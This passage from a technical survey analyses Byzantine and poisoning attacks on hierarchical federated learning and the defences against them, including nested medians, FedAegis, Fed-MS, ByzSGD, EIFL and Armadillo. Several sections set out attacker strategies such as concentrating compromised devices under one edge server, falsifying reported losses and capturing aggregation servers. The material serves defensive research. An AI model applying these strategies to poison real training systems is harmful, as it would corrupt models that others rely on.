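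Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each device is malicious with probability 25%, independently of the others. If each edge server takes a median, malicious devices capture it when they make up at least five of its nine devices, which happens with probability about 5%. The probability that they capture at least five of the nine edge servers is then about 3 in 100,000. The table compares this with the other designs.

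| Edge rule | Cloud rule | Fewest attackers for full control | Most attackers possible without full control | Chance of full control with 25% malicious at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 1 | 0 | over 99.99% |
| Average | Median | 5 | 36 | 99.98% |
| Median | Average | 5 | 36 | 36% |
| Median | Median | 25 | 56 | 0.003% |
| One flat median | none | 41 | 40 | 0.00006% |

The second and third designs have the same minimum of five, but they differ greatly when attackers are placed at random. If edge servers use an average, a single malicious device can control an edge server's result, and 92% of the edge servers have at least one such device.

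The placement of malicious devices matters as much as their number. Attackers making up 31% of the devices can control a nested median, and attackers making up 69% may fail to, depending on which edge servers they report to. Malicious devices may cluster without any planning. If one district installs a brand of smart meter with a security flaw, most of the compromised devices will be under that district's edge servers.

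The 3 in 100,000 chance also applies to only a single arrangement of devices. If the devices moved enough that every round had a new random arrangement, the chance of at least one bad round in 500 would be about 1.5%. Larger groups help against randomly placed attackers, although they lower the worst-case limit. With 51 devices per edge server instead of nine, the chance that attackers capture a given server falls from 5% to 0.006%.

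Attackers can do harm without full control. With rules that need a tolerated number b̂, the operator now has to choose one for each edge server. If 25% of all devices are malicious and the operator tolerates three in nine, which is above that average, 17% of edge servers would still have four or more malicious devices. The chance that at least one of the nine edge servers does is 80%.

### When an honest region looks like an attacker

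Averaging updates at the edge makes regional differences more pronounced in the data the cloud receives. Suppose the values sent by devices within each region have a standard deviation of 1, and the mean in one farming district is 2 higher than elsewhere. Individual devices' values overlap between the two groups. But when each edge server averages nine devices, the standard deviation falls to a third, which puts the farming district six standard deviations from the others. Its edge server then looks like an outlier, even though all nine of its devices are honest.

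The G edge rounds widen the gap, because the district's model keeps adapting to local data before the cloud combines it with the rest. If the cloud then uses a median or Krum, it may discard the district's entire contribution. The same problem arose with the children's hospital, but here the cloud cannot check whether the individual devices agree with one another.

The defence in *SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024) has this difficulty. Each edge server ranks its devices by the distance between their models and the global model. If it expects k attackers, it removes the k most distant devices and picks participants at random from the rest. The cloud then gives more weight to edge servers' models that are closer to the global model and based on more data. An honest district with unusual data would lose influence in both steps, although the cloud sets a minimum weight for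 each edge server.

Tavallaie and colleagues tested SHFL on three image datasets in 28 scenarios. They report that it reduced the effect of attacks on accuracy by up to 31% compared with plain averaging, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean. They emphasise the highest accuracy the model reached, which can hide a later collapse.

### FedAegis: a median below, reweighting above

A designer can avoid discarding whole regions by using a robust rule only at the edge and letting the cloud average whatever it receives. *FedAegis*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, takes this approach. It also changes the training objective to give more weight to examples the model handles badly, which are often the rare ones.

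Let L_k(w) be the loss of model w on training example k. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives each of the s examples the same weight, 1/s. FedAegis instead minimises the worst case over other possible weightings Q:

min over w of max over Q of { Σ_k q_k·L_k(w) − (1/β)·D(Q‖P) }.

P is the equal weighting and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now between Q and P. The second term keeps the maximum from putting all the weight on the single worst example, and makes the best weights proportional to e^(βL_k). Zhou and colleagues set β to 10, so an example whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's would get about 148 times the weight. To keep training stable, they limit the weights to between 0.6 and 6 times the normal value. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation, because it prepares the model for data that are distributed differently from the training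 set.

In each round, every participating device weights a batch of its examples and takes one training step. It sends its new model to the edge server, along with the sum of e^(βL_k) over the batch. The edge server takes the coordinate-wise median of the models. The cloud averages these medians, weighted by amount of data, and uses the reported sums to scale the example weights in the next round.

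Zhou and colleagues do not prove that FedAegis converges, so the evidence for it is experimental. They tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each device held data from only two of the ten classes. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests used 600 devices under 20 edge servers, and the CIFAR-10 test used 500 under ten. Malicious devices made up 10% of the total for MNIST, 6% for Fashion-MNIST and 1% for CIFAR-10. In each round, five edge servers took part with ten devices each.

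The attackers sent large random numbers, reversed their own updates, sent a multiple of the honest average in the opposite direction, or mislabelled their data. Mislabelling did little harm even to plain averaging. Under the other attacks, plain averaging and a flat trimmed mean failed to train. A flat median did better but lost accuracy, while FedAegis kept its average accuracy high.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the F1 score on the worst class, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The next table shows these scores under the random-number attack.

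| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAegis, mixed data at each edge server | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| FedAegis, two classes at each edge server | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Flat median | 0.32 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

FedAegis did best when each edge server had a mixture of data. When each had only two classes, as might happen with strong regional differences, accuracy on the worst class fell almost to zero on the two harder datasets. Sampling probably explains part of this, because with five edge servers per round, about nine rounds in ten would lack at least one pair of classes if the pairs were spread evenly.

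A more serious limitation of these tests is that Zhou and colleagues spread the malicious devices evenly, so each MNIST edge server had three among its 30 devices. A sample of ten could therefore never contain more than three malicious devices, and the edge median was always safe. The researchers assume that a remote attacker cannot change which edge server a device connects to, and they expect the method to work unless the compromised devices are all under one or a few edge servers.

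An attacker may still be able to choose which devices to compromise, and could then use the same 60 malicious devices to fill two of the 20 edge servers completely. At least one of those two servers would take part in 45% of rounds, and one is enough for full control because the cloud uses an average.

The reweighting is also open to attack through the losses that devices report, because edge servers take the median of the models but add up the losses. A single malicious device could report an enormous loss, which would push every example's weight down to the minimum of 0.6 and turn the reweighting off. None of the attacks in the experiments falsified the reported losses. Taking their median as well would be an obvious improvement.

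### A guarantee for any placement

Mclaughlin, Ding and colleagues, in *Byzantine-resilient Collaborative Hierarchical Non-Bayesian Learning*, prove a result that holds wherever the attackers are. Their problem is simpler than training a model. A group of devices, called agents, has to find out which of d known hypotheses is true, such as which of ten machines in a factory is faulty. Each agent keeps receiving measurements, but these may not distinguish some of the hypotheses on their own.

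The agents belong to M separate sub-networks and exchange messages with their neighbours in every round. A central server connects the sub-networks, but contacting it is expensive, so it steps in only occasionally. For each pair of hypotheses, an agent keeps one number that measures how strongly the evidence favours the first over the second. The algorithm then works as follows, where F is the largest possible number of Byzantine agents in the whole system:

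1. In sub-networks that meet the conditions below, each agent drops the F highest and F lowest numbers it receives from its neighbours. It averages the rest with its own and adds the evidence from its latest measurement.
2. Every D* rounds, the server asks for the numbers of at least 2F + 1 randomly chosen agents, including at least one from each sub-network that meets the conditions. D* is the largest number of steps a message needs to cross any of the sub-networks.
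3. The server drops the F highest and F lowest of these numbers and averages the rest.
4. It sends the result to the chosen agents in the sub-networks that do not meet the conditions, and they adopt it.

At least F + 1 sub-networks must meet two conditions. First, after removing the Byzantine agents and any F other incoming links at each honest agent, information must still be able to spread from one core group to all the honest agents. This requires fewer than a third of the agents in that sub-network to be Byzantine. Second, the core group's combined measurements must be enough to distinguish all the hypotheses. Running the algorithm also requires knowing which sub-networks qualify.

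Mclaughlin and colleagues prove that every honest agent then identifies the true hypothesis with probability 1 in the long run. Even honest agents in a mostly Byzantine sub-network do so, because they can learn from the server. In a system of nested medians, by contrast, honest devices under a captured edge server keep training from a corrupted model until the next cloud round.

The drawback is a low limit on the number of attackers. With nine sub-networks of nine agents, at most two of the 81 agents can be Byzantine, since F must be less than a third of nine. A nested median of the same size prevents any 24 attackers from taking full control of the result, but that is a much weaker guarantee than finding the right answer.

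The result does not carry over directly to federated learning. Agreement on a vector with d entries is impossible if the Byzantine share exceeds the smaller of 1/3 and 1/(d + 1). For ten hypotheses, the limit is 9%. Mclaughlin and colleagues avoid this limit by running a separate process on single numbers for each pair of hypotheses. This is manageable for ten hypotheses, which form 90 ordered pairs, but training a neural network means searching a continuous space of millions of parameters.

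### Does a hierarchy help by itself?

Some researchers have suggested that extra tiers make a system more robust even with plain averaging. In *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary system with three- and four-level hierarchies on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The three-level version divided 100 devices among 20 edge servers, and the four-level version added four servers between the edge servers and the cloud. One, five or ten devices were malicious, and in some runs all the malicious ones were in the area where two edge servers' coverage overlaps.

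Untargeted attacks did less damage in the hierarchies. When ten devices reversed the signs of their model parameters, the ordinary system's accuracy fell sharply, while that of the three- and four-level systems fell less. Random mislabelling had little effect on any of the federated systems. On MNIST, even ten malicious devices raised the error rate by only 0.2%.

Backdoors showed the opposite pattern, succeeding most often in the four-level system, less often in the three-level one and least often in the ordinary one. They barely changed accuracy on normal images. Placing the malicious devices in the overlapping area made the backdoors stronger.

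Alqattan and colleagues explain the resistance to untargeted attacks by saying that aggregation at several levels smooths out individual outliers. But a properly weighted average of averages gives each device the same influence as a single average, so nesting alone cannot have this effect. The amount of training also differed between systems. All had 20 cloud rounds, but the edge servers aggregated 40 times in the three-level system and 120 times in the four-level one.

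The extra training may account for both results. It gives honest devices more chances to undo the damage from an untargeted attack. A backdoor barely conflicts with the honest devices' training, so more rounds mainly give the attacker more time to train it into the model. *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (Alqattan, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, also credits the additional rounds for the hierarchies' higher accuracy without attacks. A fairer test would give every system the same number of local training steps.

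The danger from overlapping areas is easier to explain, because a device there can influence two edge servers. The scheme of Liu and colleagues divides such a device's weight between its servers, so its total weight in the averages does not increase. A median, however, counts the device in full at each server. If groups still have nine members and each malicious device belongs to two of them, 13 devices can fill the 25 places needed to control a nested median. An operator who uses medians should therefore count each device at only one edge server per round.

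Alqattan and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, a method that looks for and removes the parts of a trained network that respond to a hidden trigger. The cloud can apply it to the finished model without inspecting any device's update. It greatly reduced the success of backdoors in all the systems.

Mislabelled data can do more harm in other applications. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* reports that accuracy fell by 10.53% with very few malicious participants. Most of the harm was to the classes the attackers had chosen, so an intrusion detection system could miss a particular kind of attack.

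### Finding the malicious region

In *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning*, Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues (2025) later studied whether the cloud could detect which edge servers had malicious devices. They combined four measures of how much the edge servers' models differ into one score. They argue that an attacker can easily evade a single measure by sending an update that looks normal by that measure but odd by another.

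They compared regional attacks, in which the malicious devices are concentrated in one area, with attacks spread over the whole system. In the version in Alqattan's thesis, half of the devices or edge servers were malicious. The four-level hierarchy worked well against regional attacks but poorly against distributed ones, because the extra averaging hid the differences between honest and malicious groups.

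Filtering only in the cloud therefore leaves a system most exposed to attackers who spread out across edge servers, because no region looks unusual. A median at each edge server can deal with these attackers, since they are a minority there. A system that filters only at the edge, like FedAegis, is most vulnerable when attackers concentrate at one edge server, which they can then capture. A cloud filter could catch this if the captured server's model stands out from the others. Filtering in both tiers covers both cases, but it also gives an honest region with unusual data two chances of being excluded.

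### Defences that filter twice

Gouge (2025) notes in *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning* that most work on defences has dealt with systems with only clients and a server. A few recent methods are designed for hierarchies and filter at more than one stage.

In *Robust Aggregation Technique Against Poisoning Attacks in Multi-Stage Federated Learning Applications*, Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues (2024) developed a robust aggregation method for devices, edge servers and a cloud. The University of Oulu's *Robust federated learning for resilient distributed networking*, a summary of Siriwardhana's doctoral thesis, describes how it works. Each edge server groups its devices' models into clusters of similar models, removes outliers, and combines the models in each cluster. It then sends the combined models to the cloud, which selects the best cluster to build the global model.

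This gives the cloud more information than a single model per edge server would. If malicious devices form a majority under one edge server, the honest minority may still have its own cluster, which the cloud can choose. With a median at the edge, that minority would have been lost. But the cloud could also leave out an honest cluster whose data are rare.

*SHIELD (2025)* presents a defence for hierarchies with multiple layers, and reports that it protects effectively against various attack strategies across several application areas, datasets and data distributions, with negligible loss of accuracy when nobody attacks. Siriwardhana and colleagues report that their defence was effective in the 2024 experiments on an augmented-reality application. These experiments are particularly relevant because they varied the placement of the malicious devices instead of only spreading them evenly.

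*Robust hierarchical federated learning with dual-layer filtering mechanism* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DF-HFL, which estimates how each device's data are distributed and groups similar devices. It calculates a weight for each group from the group's density and a local weight for each device. It removes any device whose local weight differs from its group's weight by more than a threshold, and uses mean filtering to reduce the effect of any remaining anomalies. Comparing a device with similar ones should be fairer to unusual honest devices than comparing it with every other device. But it also gives attackers a reason to imitate a small group, where they need fewer devices to look normal.

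The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two tabular datasets, on heart disease and bank marketing. DF-HFL improved the global model's accuracy by 5.18% over plain averaging, 6.44% over MultiKrum, 29.96% over random selection and 38.98% over Krum. If these figures come from the same runs, plain averaging was more accurate than both Krum and MultiKrum, so the attacks may have been too weak to do it much harm. The improvement over plain averaging is more informative than the one over Krum, which may be largely due to Krum discarding all but one update.

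All of these filters require the edge servers to read each device's model. *TIERSECAGG (2026)* instead encrypts the exchanges in both tiers, which raises the problems of secure aggregation that a later section covers.

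## When some of the aggregating servers are malicious

A robust rule protects clients only if the server that runs it is honest. A compromised server can ignore the rule and send its clients whatever model the attacker wants. Clients that receive only this model have nothing to compare it with. Edge servers are a likely target because many stand outdoors and are easier for an attacker to reach than machines in a guarded data centre.

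An attacker who breaks into an edge server needs no malicious devices. In the earlier example of 81 devices under nine edge servers, one captured server controls the model its nine devices train from and one of the nine models that reach the cloud. If the cloud averages those nine models, this is enough to set the global model. If the cloud takes a median, the attacker needs five edge servers to set the global model, but even with fewer, the devices under each captured server lose their influence on it. An attacker who captures the cloud server can set the global model whichever rule the cloud is meant to use.

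A malicious server can harm its clients in three ways. It can read their individual updates, which may reveal some of the training data. It can alter the aggregate. It can refuse to respond to some or all of them. A defence against one of these attacks may not protect against the others.

### Fed-MS: clients filter the servers' models

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-MS*, use several edge servers and let the clients do the filtering. There are P servers, of which B are Byzantine, and every client can reach all of them. Each round has four steps:

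1. Each client trains its model for a few steps on its own data.
2. It picks one server at random and uploads its model to that server only.
3. Each honest server averages the models it has received and sends the result to every client. A Byzantine server can send anything, including different models to different clients.
4. Each client now has P models. It combines them with a trimmed mean that drops B values at each end, and starts the next round from the result.

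With ten servers, two of them malicious, a client averages the middle six values for each parameter. The result always lies within the range of the honest servers' values.

A malicious server can discard the models it receives, so in this example about a fifth of the clients lose their contribution in each round. Clients choose a server again each round, so the loss falls on different clients. In a hierarchy, the devices under a captured edge server would lose their contribution in every round.

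The malicious servers must be a minority, and clients must know an upper bound on their number. The paper gives the limit as B ≤ P/2, where B of the P servers are malicious, but trimming leaves nothing to average when B is exactly P/2. A system with ten servers can therefore tolerate at most four malicious ones.

Qi and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. Malicious servers slow this down by increasing a term in the bound proportional to 4P/(P − 2B)², where P is the number of servers and B is the number that are malicious. With ten servers, this factor is 0.4 when none are malicious, 1.1 when two are, 2.5 when three are and 10 when four are. The clients' local steps contribute 8 on the same scale, so the server term is the smaller of the two until four servers are malicious.

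This error disappears with enough training, unlike the error from malicious clients with heterogeneous data. Honest servers have no data of their own, so their averages differ only because different clients happened to upload to them, and these differences shrink as the step size falls. The proof does not cover neural networks because it requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point.

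In the experiments, 50 clients and ten servers trained a neural network on CIFAR-10. The two malicious servers in the main test added noise to their averages, replaced them with random numbers, partly reversed the latest change to the model, or sent an average from two rounds earlier. Fed-MS reached 73% to 76% accuracy under all four attacks. Training without a filter reached only 8% to 20% under the random-number and reversal attacks. Trimming one value at each end instead of two did no better, so underestimating B by just one removed the protection.

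The collapse under the reversal attack is puzzling because, by the paper's formula, each malicious server undoes 60% of the latest change, so a plain average of all ten models would still keep 88% of it. The attack in the experiment may have been stronger than the formula implies.

Qi and colleagues also varied the number of malicious servers from one to three under the noise attack. Accuracy without a filter fell from 48% to 25%, while Fed-MS stayed at about 75%. They did not test four malicious servers, where the theory predicts the largest loss. They also did not test small coordinated shifts within the spread of the honest averages, which are harder to filter out.

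Fed-MS needs no more uploads than ordinary federated averaging. This experiment used 50 per round, whereas 500 would be needed if every client uploaded to every server. Qi and colleagues therefore describe the communication needed for aggregation as unchanged. However, downloads rise from 50 to 500 per round because every server sends a model to every client. With a 40-megabyte model, each client receives 400 megabytes per round.

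Fed-MS does not tolerate malicious clients, and Qi and colleagues leave that problem to future work. The servers take plain averages, so one malicious client can control the output of whichever server it picks. If two of the ten servers are malicious and clients trim two values at each end, one malicious client adds a third bad model in 80% of rounds. The servers could take medians instead, but each receives only about five models. With ten malicious clients among the 50, a random group of five has a malicious majority about 5% of the time, so clients would have to trim more values.

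### Replicas that need not agree exactly

*Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) studied distributed training in which both servers and clients may be Byzantine. Its algorithm, ByzSGD, runs several copies of the server, called replicas. Fed-MS, which Qi and colleagues present as the first work on federated learning with Byzantine servers, came later.

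The classical way to replicate a server is to make all honest replicas process the same updates in the same order. This requires repeated rounds of agreement over vectors that can take hundreds of megabytes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observed that training does not need identical replicas, as long as they all end up with a good model. ByzSGD therefore lets them drift apart for a while and then pulls them back together:

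1. All honest servers start from the same model and send their current model to every client in each step.
2. Each client takes the coordinate-wise median of the models it receives, computes a gradient there, and sends it to every server.
3. Each server looks for the group of gradients that lie closest together, leaving out as many as may be Byzantine. It averages this group and updates its model.
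4. Every few steps, the servers exchange models, and each replaces its own with the coordinate-wise median of those it has gathered.

ByzSGD works in an asynchronous network, where messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. It needs at least 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f malicious servers, and at least 3f + 1 clients to tolerate f malicious clients. With ten servers, ByzSGD therefore tolerates two malicious ones, while Fed-MS tolerates four.

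The limit is stricter because nobody can tell a silent server from a slow one. With five servers, one of them malicious, a client can safely wait for only four models. The missing model may belong to a slow but honest server, so one of the four may still come from the malicious one.

In step 4 of the same example, suppose the four honest servers hold the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 for one parameter. If the malicious server's messages arrive last, each honest server takes the median of these four values, 0.5, and they all agree. If its messages arrive earlier, a server holding 0 may gather 0, 0, 1 and a false −100, so it stays at 0. A server holding 1 may gather 0, 1, 1 and a false 100, so it stays at 1.

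The attacker can thus prevent progress in one exchange, but it cannot push the honest servers further apart, because the median of mostly honest values lies within the range of the honest ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every pattern of message arrivals has some chance of occurring, and prove that the exchanges then bring the honest servers closer together on average. As the step size falls, the servers drift less between exchanges, and their models eventually converge. An attacker with full control over network delays could violate the assumption about message arrivals.

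If messages arrive within a known time, the number of clients required falls to 2f + 1, but the number of servers required stays the same. A client can then download one model per step instead of several. It checks whether its gradient has changed at a plausible rate and whether the model is close to the one it expected.

ByzSGD had a convergence overhead of about 32% compared with ordinary TensorFlow. Its throughput overhead was 28% to 220% in the asynchronous version and 24% to 176% in the synchronous one.

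Two features make ByzSGD hard to use in federated learning. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true of phones or hospitals. Step 3 also needs far more computation as the number of clients grows. With 20 clients, of which six may be Byzantine, a server that tries every possible group has 38,760 to compare. With 100 clients, of which 33 may be Byzantine, it has about 3 × 10²⁶.

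Neither ByzSGD nor Fed-MS stops servers from reading updates, so each extra server gives an attacker another place to read them. In ByzSGD, a single compromised server receives every client's gradients. In Fed-MS with two malicious servers out of ten, about 99% of clients will have uploaded to at least one of the two after 20 rounds. If a server does not respond, ByzSGD continues without it, but Fed-MS clients wait for a model from every server and would need a deadline to avoid stalling.

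### Keeping updates secret from the servers

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that addresses all three failures. It uses several servers, called aggregators, and tolerates t malicious ones if there are more than 3t in total.

In each round, a public formula divides the clients at random into groups, with one aggregator as the coordinator of each group. A client clips its update g and sends its coordinator

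h = g + A·s + e.

A is a public matrix, s is a secret vector, and e is a small amount of random noise. The product A·s is a mask as long as the update, although s is much shorter. In the overhead tests, updates had 25,000 entries and s had between 410 and 710.

The client also splits s into one share per aggregator, encrypts each share for its recipient, and sends them through the coordinator. The coordinator chooses a fixed number of clients from its group and asks each of the other aggregators for the sum of the shares it holds from those clients. Once enough aggregators reply, the coordinator can reconstruct the sum of the secrets and remove the combined mask from the sum of the updates. The coordinators then exchange their group totals, and each averages the totals it receives into a new global model.

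A coordinator cannot unmask one client's update without help from honest aggregators, which help only with sums over the required number of clients. It might try to isolate a client's update by requesting two sums that differ only in that client and subtracting one from the other. With four aggregators, one of them malicious, each request needs replies from three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest aggregator would receive both requests and refuse the second. The noise also limits what the sums reveal.

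**Altering the aggregate.** Aggregators check one another's calculations and jointly sign each new model. Clients accept only models with a valid signature. Honest aggregators must take part in producing that signature, so a coordinator cannot substitute its own model.

If some aggregators refuse to answer, the others proceed without waiting for the last t. Most clients ignored by a coordinator will have a different one in the next round. When one of four aggregators is silent, the chance that a client is assigned to it ten times in a row is about one in a million. A coordinator could also keep leaving out the same clients, but the other aggregators count how often it includes each client and stop helping it if the counts become too uneven.

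The protocol's coordinators also give priority to the clients they have included least often, so that slow clients are not overlooked. In an MNIST test where fast clients had only half of the ten image classes and slow clients had the other half, this priority raised accuracy from about 50% to 98%. That test used a single honest aggregator, and the tests of aggregator failures simulated crashes, so only the cryptographic argument supports the claim that the protocol protects against deliberate tampering.

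Tolerating more malicious aggregators requires more noise, which slows training. When each group total covered 16 clients, the model needed 102 rounds to reach 80% accuracy on MNIST if the protocol tolerated no malicious aggregators, and nearly 300 if it tolerated two. When each total covered 128 clients, the slowdown was much smaller, from 57 rounds to 66.

This protocol tolerates crashes by fewer than a quarter of the clients, but it assumes that no client sends a false update. The signature shows only that the aggregators correctly added up what the clients sent, so it doesn't rule out false updates. Each client also clips its own update, so a malicious client could skip the clipping.

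### Checking a single untrusted server

*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) keeps a single server and lets the clients check its work. The clients mask their models with secure aggregation, which the next section explains, and the server adds up the masked models. Ordinarily the server would then remove the combined mask, but in EIFL it returns the masked sum and the clients remove the mask themselves. The server therefore sees neither the individual models nor the global one, which is useful if the global model is commercially valuable.

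To detect tampering, each client hashes the returned sum into a short digital fingerprint and uses it to generate a random vector V. The client multiplies each entry of its own model by the matching entry of V, adds up the products, and shares the result in masked form. The clients' results should add up to the number they get from the same calculation on the global model.

Suppose three clients have the models (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2), whose sum is (6, 5). The server tampers with the masked sum so that the clients recover (6, 7) instead. If the hash gives V = (4, −1), the clients' numbers are 2, 11 and 6, which add up to 19. The false sum gives 4 × 6 − 7 = 17, so the clients detect the error. The server cannot design its change to fit V, because any change to the sum also changes V.

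This check detects an altered aggregate but cannot repair it. The clients can reject the result, but they have no other server to use. If the server does not respond, training stops, because all messages pass through it. The server could also falsely report that certain clients have dropped out, and the check would still pass because it covers only the clients the server lists as present.

EIFL assumes that clients follow the protocol and do not help the server. A malicious client could submit a false model with a matching number, and the check would pass. A client colluding with the server could give it the global model.

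With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, the added verification and encryption took each client only about 0.17 seconds per round, and the amount of data needed for verification did not grow with the model. But each client spent about 8.8 seconds per round in total, mostly on adding and removing masks. That time grows in proportion to model size, so a model with 10 million parameters would take roughly 14 minutes per round on the same desktop computer. Accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary federated averaging, mainly because EIFL rounds the parameters to 16 bits.

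The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Servers needed for f malicious ones | Reading updates | Altering the aggregate | Refusing to answer | Malicious clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-MS | 2f + 1 | Possible | Clients filter models | Needs a deadline | None |
| ByzSGD | 3f + 2 | Possible | Clients and servers filter | Training continues | Fewer than one third |
| Del Pozzo and colleagues | 3f + 1 | Masks and noise prevent it | Clients require joint signatures | Training continues | None |
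| EIFL | One server, which may be malicious | Masks prevent it | Clients detect it but lose the round | Training stops | None |

Only ByzSGD tolerates malicious clients, and it does so by letting the servers compare individual gradients, which the masks in the last two designs would prevent.

### Do one company's servers fail independently?

The guarantees for replicated servers hold as long as the number of malicious servers stays below a limit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count software bugs and hacked machines as Byzantine failures, and if a company runs the same software on every replica, either can easily affect all of them at once and exceed that limit.

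Suppose each of ten servers has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. ByzSGD tolerates up to two compromised servers and Fed-MS up to four, so the chance of exceeding the limit is 1.2% for ByzSGD and about 0.006% for Fed-MS. If there is also a 1% chance that someone steals an administrator's password that works on all ten servers, the risk for Fed-MS rises to about 1%, and adding more servers under the same password cannot reduce it below that.

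When one company runs all the replicas, replication therefore helps most against failures that affect machines separately, such as faulty hardware or physical tampering with an outdoor edge server. It helps much less against stolen credentials, a bad software update or a dishonest employee with access to everything.

It also gives little privacy from the company itself. Del Pozzo and colleagues assume that the aggregators outside the attacker's control do not pool their information. A company that runs all of them could combine the shares and unmask any client's update, leaving only that client's small amount of noise to protect it. EIFL avoids this problem because its protection depends on keys that the clients hold.

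Servers run by separate organisations are more likely to fail independently. Five hospitals could each run one, with their own administrators and preferably different software. With ByzSGD, five servers and five clients would be just enough to tolerate one hospital whose server and client were both compromised, but ByzSGD's proof would apply only if all five hospitals had similar patients. The hospitals could also drop the servers and exchange models directly, as in peer-to-peer training.

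## When the server cannot see individual updates

Most robust rules require the server to read each update. The protocols of Del Pozzo and colleagues and of Liao and colleagues prevent the server from reading individual updates, but they assume that no client sends a false update.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) drops that assumption. It lets a single server add up updates from many phones without seeing any individual update, and malicious clients cannot prevent the server from getting a valid sum. They can still send false updates that stay within a size limit.

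### How a server adds numbers it cannot read

Secure aggregation usually hides each update behind a random mask that cancels out in the sum. Suppose two clients have the updates 7 and 12. They agree on a random number from 0 to 99, say 58, and keep it secret from the server. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 is followed by 0. One client adds 58 to its update and sends 65. The other subtracts 58 and gets −46, which wraps around to 54. The server adds 65 and 54 and gets 119, which wraps around to the correct sum, 19. The server cannot learn anything about an update from that client's message alone, because every mask from 0 to 99 was equally likely.

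With only two clients, each could subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's, so practical systems combine many more. In the usual design, each client shares masks with several others. If a client drops out after its partners have sent their messages, the masks they share no longer cancel, and the server needs extra rounds to remove them.

A server that receives only the sum of the updates can compute their average but not their median. The updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −96 from the first section add up to −92, and so do five updates of −18.4. The server receives −92 in both cases, although the median is 1.0 for the first set and −18.4 for the second. It cannot run Krum either, because it cannot compute the distances between updates from their sum.

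Norm clipping is easier to keep when the server cannot see individual updates, because it treats each update separately. A client can clip its own update before masking it, and the server then needs only a proof that the client did so.

### Armadillo's two layers

In Armadillo, a client encrypts its update x as

y = A·s + e + Δ·x.

As in the protocol of Del Pozzo and colleagues, the public matrix A turns a short secret key s, here with 256 entries, into a mask. The term e is random noise, and Δ is a large fixed number. Because x contains only whole numbers, multiplying it by Δ leaves wide gaps between possible results, so the server can later remove the noise by rounding.

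The server adds up the encrypted updates:

Σy = A·Σs + Σe + Δ·Σx.

If the server knew the sum of the keys, Σs, it could subtract A·Σs and round off the noise to get the exact sum of the updates, without knowing any individual key. This reduces the problem of secretly adding vectors with up to about 16,000 entries to secretly adding keys with 256 entries.

A committee of 512 randomly chosen clients, called decryptors, handles this smaller sum. Each client splits its key into 512 shares and encrypts one for each decryptor. Any 76 shares reveal nothing about the key, while 332 correct ones are enough to recover it. Each decryptor adds up the shares it receives from the clients and sends the server the total. These totals are shares of Σs, the sum of the keys, so the server can recover Σs without learning any individual key. It can do so even if 180 decryptors fail to answer or 90 send false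 totals.

### What clients have to prove

A malicious client could ruin the sum by encrypting its update with one key and sending out shares of another. The server would then subtract the wrong mask and get random numbers. To prevent this, each client sends commitments, which fix its secret values without revealing them, and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about those values is true without disclosing anything else. Each client has to prove that:

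- it encrypted its update correctly, with noise small enough to round away;
- its shares belong to the key it used;
- its update is within the limits on total length and on the size of each entry.

The length proof relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. For a length limit B, the client finds whole numbers a₁ to a₄ such that

B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄².

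Suppose B is 10 and the update is (3, 5, 4), whose squared length is 50. The remainder, 100 − 50 = 50, equals 5² + 5² + 0² + 0², so the client can prove the equation. The update (9, 9, 1) has a squared length of 163, which leaves −63, and squares cannot add up to a negative number. Because the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime, the client must also prove that its numbers are too small for wrapping to make a false equation hold. A similar proof covers each entry.

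### Three rounds

Each aggregation takes three rounds of communication:

1. The server contacts the selected clients. Each sends its encrypted update, commitments, proofs and encrypted shares.
2. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and forwards the other clients' shares to the decryptors. A decryptor that receives a share that does not match its commitment sends a complaint.
3. The server checks the complaints and tells all decryptors which clients to leave out. They add up the shares of the remaining clients, and the server uses the totals to decrypt the sum.

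The decryptors must agree on the list of clients in step 3. If one included a client that another left out, their totals would cover different sets of clients and could not be combined. A malicious decryptor might also falsely accuse an honest client, so each complaint must include evidence that the server can check.

Only the first round involves all the clients. The decryptors' extra work is small, at about 0.08 seconds each for 1,000 clients.

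### Armadillo and earlier systems

Ma and colleagues compare Armadillo with several earlier systems that check encrypted updates. In the table, n is the number of clients, d the number of parameters and c the committee size.

| System | Rounds | What it can check | If a client cheats | A client's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | Any chosen property | Server leaves it out | n²d |
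| RoFL | 6 | Length and entry size | Server aborts | d log n |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | Length and entry size | Server aborts | d log n |
| ACORN-robust | 9 to 13 | Length and entry size | Server leaves it out | d log n + log² n |
| Armadillo | 3 | Length and entry size | Server leaves it out | d + c |

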